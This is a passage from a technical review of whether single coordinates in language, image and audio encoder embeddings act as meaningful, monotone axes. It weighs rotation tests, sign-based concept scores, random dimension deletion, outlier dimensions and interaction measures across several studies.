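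The same study compared networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the ventral visual stream, the part of the brain associated with object recognition, better than vision transformers did. Under an ordinary linear fit, the networks matched it almost equally well. This pattern would be expected if ReLU outputs make the axes special and transformer outputs do not, although the networks also differ in other ways. DINOv2 and SigLIP's image encoder are vision transformers, so the strong results for convolutional networks may not apply to them.

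Neuroscientists have a parallel debate about whether single neurons matter or only the geometry of whole populations. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) addresses this debate. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains that "privileged" in this work means that certain responses of single neurons recur across people even though other responses would give the same geometry and information. According to de Varda and colleagues, the journal version of the study by Khosla and colleagues found such axes in human visual and auditory cortex and in networks for images and sound. For perceptual cortex and convolutional networks, the original axes were fairly close to the best that any rotation could achieve.

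### Partly special axes in language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama and Mamba. They averaged each model's residual stream over the tokens of a text, much as many text encoders do. They then matched single axes to the coordinates of another model, to small brain regions in people reading the same sentences, and to linguistic features. Some features were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and others were ratings of words. They chose each match on one set of items, measured it on another, and averaged the results over ten random rotations.

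| Target | Original minus rotated correlation | Comparisons with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
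| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original axes did slightly better on every target. For other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The rotated figure is probably this high because a few strong directions affect most coordinates, so almost any axis picks up some of them. The twelve comparisons are not fully independent, since four of the models are sizes of GPT-2 and three are sizes of Mamba. Still, the original axes had a higher average correlation for all eight targets at each of four depths. At the last layer, which is the closest to an output embedding, the difference was statistically significant for every target.

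De Varda and colleagues matched by free choice, the method that Khosla and Williams criticise. This probably inflates the correlations, but it does so both before and after rotation, because rotation doesn't change the number of axes.

They also searched for the rotation that gives the best match. With one shared rotation for all the linguistic tasks, the correlations reached 0.58 to 0.78, far above those of the original axes. For a single yes-or-no label, the best rotation only has to point one axis in the most informative direction, which is roughly what a linear probe finds. The tasks contain 23 labels and ratings, and each model has at least 768 axes to assign to them. The gap therefore shows that linear probes can find much more information than the best single coordinate contains. When the analysis included all language-responsive brain regions, the original axes' match to brain responses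 was about a third of the way from that of a random rotation to that of the best one.

The advantage of the original axes comes mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differ only in random seed, at five sizes and 29 stages of training. Correlations were higher on the original axes than on rotated ones by 0.003 at the start, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after roughly 60 billion tokens, so it might not appear in a short training run.

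They found a related pattern in linear classifiers. They fitted ridge regressions, which have an L2 penalty, to predict the linguistic features. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates in the original basis than after random rotations. This concentration helps methods that search for a few useful coordinates, such as the genetic programming of Khorshidi and colleagues, although coordinates with large weights can also be suppressors.

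### Rotation or relabelling

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by a uniformly random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine Pythia models trained from different seeds, each with 70 million parameters and 512 coordinates. For pairs of models, McCann found the rotation that best converts one model's activations into the other's and measured its distance from the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The average distance was 31.99, compared with a prediction of √(2·512) = 32 for a random rotation.

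However, two networks could have exactly the same axes and still number them differently. Nothing in training would make the same axis number 17 in both. A fair test therefore has to distinguish a random rotation from a mere relabelling, and this distance can't do so. For any rotation of d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·(sum of the diagonal entries of R)

The diagonal entries of a random rotation are small and nearly cancel out, so the distance is about √(2d). A relabelling has a 1 on the diagonal for each coordinate that keeps its number and a 0 for every other coordinate. A random relabelling leaves one coordinate in place on average, which gives a distance of about √(2·511) = 31.97. The middle 80% of McCann's values lie between 31.94 and 32.03, which is consistent with both a random rotation and a random relabelling.

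McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, which are spread almost evenly around a circle. The test found no difference (p ≈ 1.000), but a relabelling of the coordinates would pass it too. A relabelling that moves every coordinate one place along has perfectly evenly spaced eigenvalues. A typical random relabelling of 512 coordinates consists of about seven separate cycles, each with evenly spaced eigenvalues. The distribution of all its eigenvalues would differ from an even one by at most about 0.014, and the test can detect only differences of about 0.06 or more.

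Most of the other evidence has the same limitation. McCann trained sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. At most layers, an autoencoder from one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess would. After applying R, it explained 85–99% of the variance. This shows that the two models contain similar information, but if they differed only by a relabelling, the autoencoder would also fail and R would also repair it. Similarly, the correlation between the dictionary entries' activity in two models rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. A more informative test would apply only the best relabelling and measure how much of the autoencoder's performance returns.

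One of McCann's measures, the distance from R to the closest relabelling, does separate the two explanations. It would be 0 if the models had the same axes in a different order, and 22.6 if half of the axes were also negated. The measured value is 29.6, so the models do not share most of their axes.

This does not rule out a weak preference. Even a random rotation is closer to its best relabelling than to the identity, because the relabelling can be chosen to match the largest entries. McCann attributes the whole drop from 32.0 to 29.6 to this effect but gives no figure for simulated rotations. A rough calculation suggests the distance for a random rotation would fall to about 29.9, or 29.7 if the relabelling could also negate axes. The measured value is slightly lower than both, which might mean a few axes are partly shared. One perfectly shared axis would lower the distance by only about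 0.03, so running the same procedure on simulated rotations would be a sensitive test.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. De Varda and colleagues also tested pairs of Pythia models, including the 70-million-parameter size, and found differences of only about 0.01 to 0.02 between original and rotated correlations. An advantage this small could easily go unnoticed in a matrix that otherwise looks random. "Uniformly random" describes these models better than "shared axes" would, though it is too strong.

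Axes seem more stable within a single training run. McCann compared one model after 3,000 and 143,000 steps and found that the map between the two checkpoints was at a distance of 16.8 from the identity, which implies an average diagonal entry of about 0.72. Most coordinates kept much of their direction through nearly all of training. This is one comparison at one layer, but it suggests that the axes depend partly on how the run started.

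*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides more evidence that transformers can work equally well in different bases. Two models the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained from different seeds, represented concepts along directions about 90 degrees apart, even after Oskin aligned the models by their outputs. Oskin then chose a random basis before training and added a penalty that encouraged the middle layers to organise their activity along it. The penalty worked, and the models' quality did not change. Like the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, these models show that a network can do without its usual axes, but not that ordinary training leaves those axes no different from random directions.

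There may also be special directions that aren't coordinate axes. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that activity in 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters is organised around the direction that raises the score of the token the model is about to predict. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, and there are far more tokens than coordinates, so most of these directions can't be coordinate axes.

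### What this means for one frozen encoder

An axis can be special because it recurs in other networks or because it lines up with something people can name. De Varda and colleagues distinguish these two claims, and only the second matters to someone auditing a single frozen encoder. But the two are connected, because if the axes of two encoders both lined up closely with the same features, they would match each other after relabelling. The axes of different language models match only weakly, so it is unlikely that most of them follow a common set of features. A few still could, and each model could also have axes that follow features of its own.

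None of these studies rotated the output of ModernBERT, DINOv2 or SigLIP and measured how well single axes separate classes. To do this, one would compute the AUC of each class's best coordinate on new items, before and after several random rotations.

The coordinates need equal variance before the rotation, or the comparison will favour the original axes for a trivial reason. Suppose three of 768 coordinates have standard deviations 20 times as large as the rest and contain no information about the class. They are easy to ignore before the rotation, but afterwards they make up about 61% of the variance of a typical axis and obscure any class information in the other coordinates.

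## How well single coordinates separate a class

Some coordinates may separate a class well even if most axes are arbitrary. To find them, one can score each coordinate separately and pick the best one for each class. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did this for 175 concepts in four language models, using only the sign of each coordinate.

### The sign score

Nalagatla and colleagues passed every token in a model's vocabulary through the model on its own, after the usual start-of-text marker. They recorded the signs of the residual stream three quarters of the way through the layers. The concepts included animals, emotions, professions and code constructs, each with 50 hand-picked anchor words. For a given coordinate, let p⁺ be the share of a concept's anchors with a positive value and p⁻ the share of all other tokens with a positive value. The coordinate's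 score is

max((1 + p⁺ − p⁻)/2, (1 − p⁺ + p⁻)/2)

Taking the maximum lets either sign indicate the concept. If a coordinate is positive for 92% of the anchors and 18% of the other tokens, its score is (1 + 0.92 − 0.18)/2 = 0.87. This score equals the AUC of the sign alone, with ties counted as half.

A coordinate with a score of 0.87 is far from a usable detector for a rare concept. If 18% of Gemma 3-4B's roughly 262,000 tokens have the "right" sign, that is about 47,000 tokens, and only about one in a thousand of them would be an anchor.

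The score also depends on where zero lies among the coordinate's values. If half of the other tokens are positive and half negative, even a coordinate that is positive for every anchor scores only 0.75. A higher score requires zero to lie between the concept and most other tokens, so a coordinate whose values separate the concept perfectly could still get a mediocre sign score.

### Results for words

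| Model | Coordinates | Best coordinate, average over concepts | Chance level | AUC of combined signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.874 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.999 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.998 |

The chance level is well above 0.5 because it applies to the best of thousands of coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues estimated it by drawing 100 random sets of 50 tokens, finding the best coordinate for each set, and taking the 95th percentile of the scores. In every model, the best coordinate for each concept scored above this level. The best scores averaged between 0.85 and 0.92 in every layer.

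The comparison with chance is fair only if the concepts also have about 50 tokens each. In a separate test on Gemma, Nalagatla and colleagues count only 153 concepts with at least ten single-token anchors, with a median of 11. If the concepts in the main results have that few tokens, the chance level is too low. Eleven tokens all have the same sign on an unrelated, balanced coordinate with probability 2/2,048, so this would happen on two or three of 2,560 coordinates and give a best score of about 0.75. The reported averages are still well above that.

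With random weights, the best coordinates in three of the models scored 0.60 to 0.68 on average, about the chance level for 50 tokens. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84 in this comparison, lower than in the main results, and Nalagatla and colleagues don't explain the difference. Training makes single coordinates more informative, but by less than the main results alone would suggest.

The near-perfect AUCs in the last column come from groups of coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues select all coordinates that score at least 0.75 for a concept and score each token by the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. In the separate test on Gemma, the median group had 41 coordinates and reached an AUC of 0.990 on anchors that they had not used to select it. If ten independent coordinates each have the expected sign for 75% of members and 25% of non-members, their combined AUC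 is above 0.99, so we can infer little about a group's best coordinate from the group's near-perfect AUC.

Single words are also an easy case. When the same groups were used to detect concepts in running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model, and about 42% of the coordinates changed sign. Context sometimes helped. In Qwen 3.5-4B, 93% of the vehicle coordinates had the expected sign for "train" in a sentence about a vehicle, compared with 45% in a sentence that used another sense of the word. But "copper" had a higher score for metal in the sentence that used another sense than in the one about the metal. A text embedding summarises many such words, so the results for isolated tokens may not carry over to the topics or sentiment of whole texts.

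### Images and sounds

For images, Nalagatla and colleagues compared the 768-coordinate version of DINOv2 with ViT-Base, a vision transformer of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. They tested both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, such as birds and furniture. The best coordinate scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 classes in DINOv2 and for 11 in ViT-Base. Training on labels therefore seems to help single coordinates separate classes, but DINOv2 has informative coordinates even though it was trained without labels.

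The fixed threshold of 0.70 favours small classes, some of which contain very few photographs. The last column below shows how many of the 768 coordinates would pass by chance if each were unrelated to the class and positive for half of all images.

| Class | Photographs | Best DINOv2 score | Coordinates above 0.70 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 11 | 0.736 | 9 | 9 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 2 | 5 |
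| Cat | 13 | 0.780 | 26 | 3 |
| Primate | 18 | 0.819 | 30 | 0.1 |
| Bird | 38 | 0.701 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0 | 0 |

Flowers and furniture pass the threshold with no more coordinates than chance would produce. Dogs fail it, but their score of 0.666 is strong evidence, because with 118 photographs the best unrelated coordinate would reach only about 0.58. The count of 9 out of 12 therefore includes classes with weak evidence and leaves out one with strong evidence. Nalagatla and colleagues also report that all 12 classes beat random sets of images at layer 11 of DINOv2, so the encoder probably has some informative coordinates for every class.

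The single coordinates that separated classes best were in an audio transformer trained on labelled sounds. With 40 clips per class, the best coordinate scored above 0.80 for 47 of 50 classes and reached 0.97 for trains.

### What a random basis would give

None of these controls rotates the coordinates. An untrained network contains little information about the concepts, so its coordinates would be uninformative in any basis. The comparison with random sets of tokens shows that the concepts are real, but not that the original axes represent them better than other axes would.

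A simple model shows what to expect from arbitrary axes. Suppose a class has the same spread as all other items, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and its mean is shifted by a distance δ. A random axis in D dimensions makes some angle with the shift, and the cosine of that angle is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√D. Among 2,560 random axes, the largest cosine is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, so the best axis sees a shift of

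3.7·δ/√2,560 ≈ 0.07·δ

The common approximation √(2·ln D/D) gives 0.08·δ. If the cut-off lies halfway between the class and the rest, an axis with a shift of s has a score of Φ(s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| δ | Score of the best random axis | Random axes scoring at least 0.75 | Cosine similarity of two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.04 |
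| 20 | 0.77 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 59 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 225 | 0.38 |

A linear probe along the direction of the shift would have an AUC above 0.999 in every row. The last column gives the typical cosine similarity between two class members, δ²/(δ² + D), measured from the centre of the other items. This similarity can be used to judge whether a value of δ is realistic.

With δ = 30, the best axis of a random basis scores 0.86, and 59 axes score above 0.75. A δ of 30 requires a cosine similarity of only 0.26 between members of a concept, which is plausible for words of the same category. Nalagatla and colleagues found similar results on Gemma, with best scores of 0.85 to 0.88 and a median group of 41 coordinates, so their scores can arise without any special axes.

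The calculation doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, because real activations are not spread equally in every direction and zero won't lie halfway between the class and the rest on every axis. A rotation also moves each axis's zero point relative to the data, which could lower sign scores even if the axes separated the class just as well. A rotation test should therefore use the coordinates' values, not just their signs. In direct rotation tests by de Varda and colleagues, the original axes of language models had only a small advantage over rotated ones, which fits the idea that much of a good score comes from large differences between classes.

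### Do probe weights agree with single coordinates?

Nalagatla and colleagues also give some indication of how often a probe's weight and its coordinate's association with the concept have opposite signs in a real network. They trained linear probes on the same concepts and compared the sign of each weight with the direction in which the coordinate separates the concept by itself. Each concept had 306 to 493 coordinates with a score above 0.70, and the signs agreed for 91–98% of them. For the 40 best coordinates per concept, agreement was 96–99%. The rank correlation between the weights and the signed scores was 0.77 to 0.82.

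This supports reading a strong coordinate's direction from its weight. But an AUC threshold of 0.70 excludes most suppressors, including x_2 in the earlier example, which had an AUC of 0.66.

The fitting method may also explain part of the agreement. A strong L2 penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the probe gives every item nearly the same probability. Each weight is then roughly proportional to the difference between the class means on its coordinate, which makes the signs agree automatically. Repeating the comparison with several penalties would show how much of the agreement is due to the data.

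Nalagatla and colleagues also found that a small neural network detected the concepts barely better than a linear probe, so detecting these concepts requires little nonlinearity.

### Removing half of the coordinates

If separating a class depended on one coordinate, deleting coordinates at random would sometimes make the class inseparable and sometimes have no effect. Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six text encoders on 14 retrieval tasks and 12 classification tasks in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. They deleted a share of the coordinates at random, measured performance, and repeated this ten times.

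With half of their coordinates removed, the encoders kept 95–98% of their original classification performance and 87–98% of their retrieval performance (almost 100% for one encoder on a smaller retrieval benchmark). The results barely varied between the ten random choices of coordinates. The classification percentages overstate how much useful performance remains, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task. A classifier that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy does no better than guessing, yet it keeps 56% of its original performance. Even so, a loss of 2–5% is small.

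The random-axis model explains how a class can have excellent single coordinates and also survive the loss of half of them. If the shift is spread evenly over D coordinates, keeping k of them reduces the separation from δ to

δ·√(k/D)

With δ = 30, keeping half of the coordinates reduces the separation to 21, and keeping a tenth reduces it to 9.5. A probe is nearly perfect in both cases. The best single coordinate has an AUC of 0.86, but dozens of coordinates carry similar evidence. With δ = 10, no single coordinate separates the classes well, yet a probe on a random tenth of the coordinates still has an AUC of 0.99.

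A coordinate can therefore be enough for an auditor to make a rough decision about the class, even though deleting it might barely change the classifier's decisions. Redundancy could also explain why most of the runs by Khorshidi and colleagues seem not to have used even the most frequently selected sentiment coordinate.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in image networks. A probe trained on a random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates came within 5% of the full probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper calls an embedding redundant if part of it performs as well as the whole, and calls that redundancy diffused if many random parts do. For large enough k, k random coordinates did about as well as the k directions of greatest variance.

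The share of coordinates that can be deleted depends on the task. ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its coordinates and keep 90% of its full accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but it can lose only 20% on a dataset with 102 kinds of flowers. Deleting coordinates can also make accuracy more uneven across classes. This matters for one-versus-rest decisions, because average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy falls for a class that relied on a few of the deleted coordinates.

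Retrieval also tends to need more coordinates than classification. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five text encoders kept 94–98% of their retrieval quality with 512 coordinates. With only 64, one encoder kept 80% and another 63%.

### Why the losses are small

Takeshita and colleagues offer a different explanation, that many coordinates are harmful. When they deleted one coordinate at a time, average classification performance rose for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates of E5-large, one of the six encoders. Random deletion would then remove both helpful and harmful coordinates, and the effects would mostly cancel.

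However, the individual effects are tiny. For E5-large, all the averages lay between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. If these differences were pure noise, about half of the coordinates would still appear harmful. Stronger evidence is that removing many "harmful" coordinates together improved retrieval for some encoders, while removing only the "helpful" ones quickly made it worse. If the coordinates were selected and tested on the same queries, some of this difference is a selection effect. A test on new queries would show how many coordinates are really harmful.

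They reject correlation between coordinates as the explanation because the average correlation fell while they trained an encoder based on the language model T5, but the effect of deleting half the coordinates stayed about the same. The correlation fell only from about 0.095 to 0.090, though, so this test could hardly have detected an effect.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found evidence that shared variation matters. They studied encoders that receive a task instruction along with the text, and trained a logistic classifier on only the first few coordinates of the embeddings. With two of its 3,584 coordinates, the encoder gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.3 over five classification tasks, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024 of its coordinates (75.7). Choosing coordinates at random instead of taking the first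 ones made no important difference.

Two arbitrary coordinates can separate a class this well only if almost every coordinate contains information about it. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated how many numbers are needed to describe the variation in each set of embeddings. For gte-Qwen2, the estimate was about 22 with classification instructions and 32 to 38 with instructions for retrieval or for comparing sentences. The variance was also much less evenly spread with classification instructions. If a few strong directions contain the class information, almost every coordinate reflects them and can be used as an axis. Such coordinates may be monotone for the class, but they largely repeat the same signal rather than represent separate features.

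Coordinates can be redundant in this way without being correlated. In the random-axis model, many coordinates are informative about the same class even though their noise is independent. Nalagatla and colleagues found almost no statistical dependence between the signs of random pairs of coordinates across the vocabulary. That is compatible with redundancy, since a concept with 50 tokens out of 262,000 barely affects an average over all tokens.

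Some tasks have little redundancy. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the final activations of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell from 68% to about 58% on multiple-choice questions, but from 76% to about 1% on school mathematics problems. A written solution needs a long sequence of correct tokens, so small losses probably accumulate. If each of 200 tokens were still right 98% of the time, only about 2% of the solutions would be free of errors.

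### How many coordinates a property needs

In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) looked for the coordinates that matter most for particular properties of a sentence. They used a language model to generate 1,000 sentence pairs for each property, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" for negation. They embedded each sentence with BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet by averaging the token vectors.

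The ranking of coordinates combined three measures: whether a coordinate's values shifted consistently within pairs, how much it revealed about which version of the sentence it came from, and its weight in a logistic classifier. Coordinates were then added in order of rank until a new classifier using only those coordinates reached 95% of the accuracy of a classifier using all coordinates.

| Property | Example of the change | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
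|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | "is red" to "could be red" | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity | "passed" to "failed" | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity | "two cookies" to "several cookies" | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | "is" to "is not" | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | "flows" to "flowed" | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier | "easy" to "surprisingly easy" | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness | "the bird" to "a bird" | 25 | 1 | 1 |
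| Voice | "won the game" to "was won by" | 30 | 1 | 263 |

These counts are upper limits, because the highest-ranked coordinates may repeat the same information and a smaller set could do as well. Most are small, but they vary widely between encoders. For example, voice takes one coordinate in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet. Whether a property has its own axis therefore depends on the encoder at least as much as on the property.

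Even the single coordinates in GPT-2 may not be specific to the property they separate. Karwa and Singh trained a classifier for voice on the top 25 coordinates for intensifiers, and it reached 99% accuracy. A classifier for factuality trained on the top 25 coordinates for negation reached 99.75%. Sentence length may explain this, since the second sentence is longer than the first in the example pairs for all four properties. A coordinate that tracks length would look like an axis for each of them. Testing on pairs of equal length would rule out this explanation.

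The evidence for a class isn't spread evenly over all coordinates. Classifiers using only BERT's 100 lowest-ranked coordinates were 52% accurate for voice and 54% for definiteness, close to guessing.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known coordinate with a single apparent meaning comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 coordinates to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels. They then fitted a logistic classifier with an L1 penalty and noticed that one coordinate strongly influenced its decisions.

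On IMDB film reviews, the values of this coordinate formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A single threshold on it classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 coordinates. Fixing its value while the network generated new reviews made them mostly positive or mostly negative.

Their network differs from a transformer encoder in ways that could favour single coordinates. Its gates act on each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does. Sentiment is also unusually useful for predicting the next byte in product reviews, because the reviews are full of it.

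Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron and trained the classifier on the remaining coordinates. Accuracy hardly changed and sometimes improved. A classifier on 100 random coordinates did better than one on the sentiment neuron alone. So even this coordinate was sufficient but not necessary. Radford and colleagues found that the other 4,095 coordinates added only 0.58 points, but this doesn't mean that those coordinates lacked the information.

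A later paper on transformers, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, reports that a single direction in activation space captures most sentiment information across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. This supports a monotone axis for sentiment, but the axis can combine many coordinates.

### Outlier coordinates

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested whether a single outlier coordinate of a language model is enough for a task. They retrained eight models on five yes-or-no language tasks. In each model, they took the coordinate with the largest variance and searched for the threshold that best separated the two answers.

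| Model | Average loss from using one coordinate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3% |
| ALBERT | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 7% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% |
| Pythia-70M | 13% |
| BERT | 16% |
| DistilBERT | 19% |
| RoBERTa | 19% |

When classifying sentiment with GPT-2, the single coordinate was 91.7% accurate and the whole model was 91.8% accurate. The largest outlier isn't always the best coordinate to use. When judging whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's performance fell 23% using just its largest outlier, but 0.6% using just its fifth-largest.

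These results are weaker evidence about frozen embeddings because retraining adapts the encoder to the task. Retraining can move the two answers so far apart that many coordinates separate them, as in the rows with large δ above. It also makes the reported link between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy partly automatic, since a large gap between the two answers along a coordinate increases that coordinate's variance.

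Takeshita and colleagues found that outliers matter much less in frozen encoders, although they defined outliers by unusual average values instead of large variance. For five of their six encoders, removing the outliers affected retrieval no more than removing the same number of ordinary coordinates. In the sixth, E5-Mistral, retrieval quality was 0.651 without the 32 outliers and 0.626 without 32 other coordinates, so the outliers hurt retrieval on balance.

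## When nonlinear and interaction effects dominate

A coordinate fails as a monotone axis for a class if its effect on that class reverses. Curvature can reverse the effect within the coordinate's range, and interaction can reverse it from one item to another.

### Measuring curvature and interaction

A function f has curvature along a coordinate if equal steps change it by unequal amounts, so that for some step h

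f(x + h) − 2·f(x) + f(x − h) ≠ 0

A curved function is still monotone as long as its slope keeps the same sign. For example, exp(x) is curved everywhere but always rises, whereas x² falls until x = 0 and then rises.

Two coordinates interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. To check this, take a low and a high value of each (a and a′ for x_1, b and b′ for x_2), keep everything else fixed, and compute the double difference:

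[f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′)] − [f(a′, b) − f(a, b)]

The first bracket is the effect of raising x_1 when x_2 is high, and the second is the effect when x_2 is low. If the double difference is nonzero for any choice of values, the coordinates interact. It is always zero for an additive function, however curved its parts are. For x_1·x_2 it equals (a′ − a)(b′ − b).

Whether a function has interactions also depends on the axes. With the rotated coordinates u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_2 − x_1)/√2,

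x_1·x_2 = (u² − v²)/2

The left side is pure interaction. The right side is a sum of two curves with no interaction at all.

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic summarises the interaction between two coordinates over a whole dataset. Let PD_1 and PD_2 be their partial dependence curves, and let PD_12 be the average prediction when both coordinates are set at once, with all three shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

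H² = Σ_i [PD_12(x_i1, x_i2) − PD_1(x_i1) − PD_2(x_i2)]² / Σ_i PD_12(x_i1, x_i2)²

H² is 0 if the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and 1 if the separate effects are flat but the joint effect is not.

Suppose f = x_1·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are independent and normally distributed with means 0 and m and standard deviation 1. Then H² = 1/(1 + m²), and increasing x_1 lowers f for every item with a negative x_2.

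| Mean of x_2 | H² | Items for which x_1 lowers f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

In this example, a small H² means that the coordinate's sign is reliable for nearly every item.

ModernBERT's 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, so it is more practical to start with a version of H that measures the interaction between one coordinate and all the others together. Khorshidi and colleagues report no interaction measure. Computing one would show whether their weaker third coordinates have curved effects, interactions or both.

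H relies on partial dependence, so it may include combinations of values that never occur. It is also a ratio, so it can be close to 1 for a coordinate whose total effect is negligible. Reporting the double differences avoids the problem with the ratio.

### Interactions that come from the sigmoid

Two features can interact in a classifier's probability even if they don't interact in its class score. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has the score x_1 + x_2. Raising x_1 from 0 to 2 always adds 2 to the score, but it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 when x_2 is 0 and from 0.88 to 0.98 when x_2 is 2. The double difference, which is the second increase minus the first, is 0 for the score and −0.28 for the probability.

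For a linear score with weights w_1 and w_2, the strength of this interaction at any point is

d²p/(dx_1 dx_2) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)·w_1·w_2

The interaction is zero at p = 0.5 and has opposite signs above and below that value. It changes the size of a coordinate's effect but never its direction.

A reversal, where raising x_1 raises the output for some items and lowers it for others, is more serious because no increasing transformation of the output can remove it. With two classes, reversals therefore appear in both the score and the probability or in neither. With more classes, a softmax can create reversals in the probability even if all the scores are additive.

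### Linear and nonlinear classifiers compared

A common way to look for interactions is to fit a linear and a nonlinear classifier to the same frozen embeddings. If the nonlinear one is clearly better, the class depends on curvature or interactions that a weighted sum of coordinates misses.

Nalagatla and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small neural network of 128 hidden units. On DINOv2 embeddings, the network raised the AUC from 0.931 to 0.938, about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score. On the image and audio transformers trained with labels, it gave no improvement. On 175 word concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B, it was slightly worse on average at every training size. At the largest size, its AUC was 0.9987, compared with 0.9992 for logistic regression.

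In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) made a similar comparison for quantities instead of classes. They fitted a linear regression and a two-layer neural network to the embeddings of seven image encoders, including DINOv2, and computed Spearman's ρ between the true and predicted order of new images. They also tested encoders with random weights and encoders retrained for each task. The table shows averages over the encoders for six of their eleven comparisons.

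| Attribute | Random weights | Linear | Neural network | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech A) | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Image quality (KonIQ-10k) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head tilted sideways | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

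In nine of the eleven comparisons, the neural network improved ρ by less than 0.04. The two exceptions were turning the head left or right and tilting it sideways. Even for these, retraining the encoder helped far more than the neural network did, so most of the missing information is either absent from the frozen embeddings or very hard to extract. The choice of encoder also mattered more than nonlinearity. For left–right turns, DINOv2 reached 0.80 with a linear regression, while none of the three encoders trained on image–caption pairs exceeded 0.44.

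The third study comes from astronomy. Madarász, Marton and Audard (2026), in *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning*, trained an encoder without labels on the changing brightness of 25,906 stars and other objects. They then sorted the objects into 14 classes with logistic regression and with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. On 5,550 objects held out for testing, the SVM had a balanced accuracy (the average share of each class that it identifies) of 78.4%, compared with 77.1% for logistic regression. In separate experiments, they varied the number of coordinates:

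| Coordinates | Gap in points | Logistic regression | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 60.7% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 4.3 | 68.7% | 73.0% |
| 32 | 3.4 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
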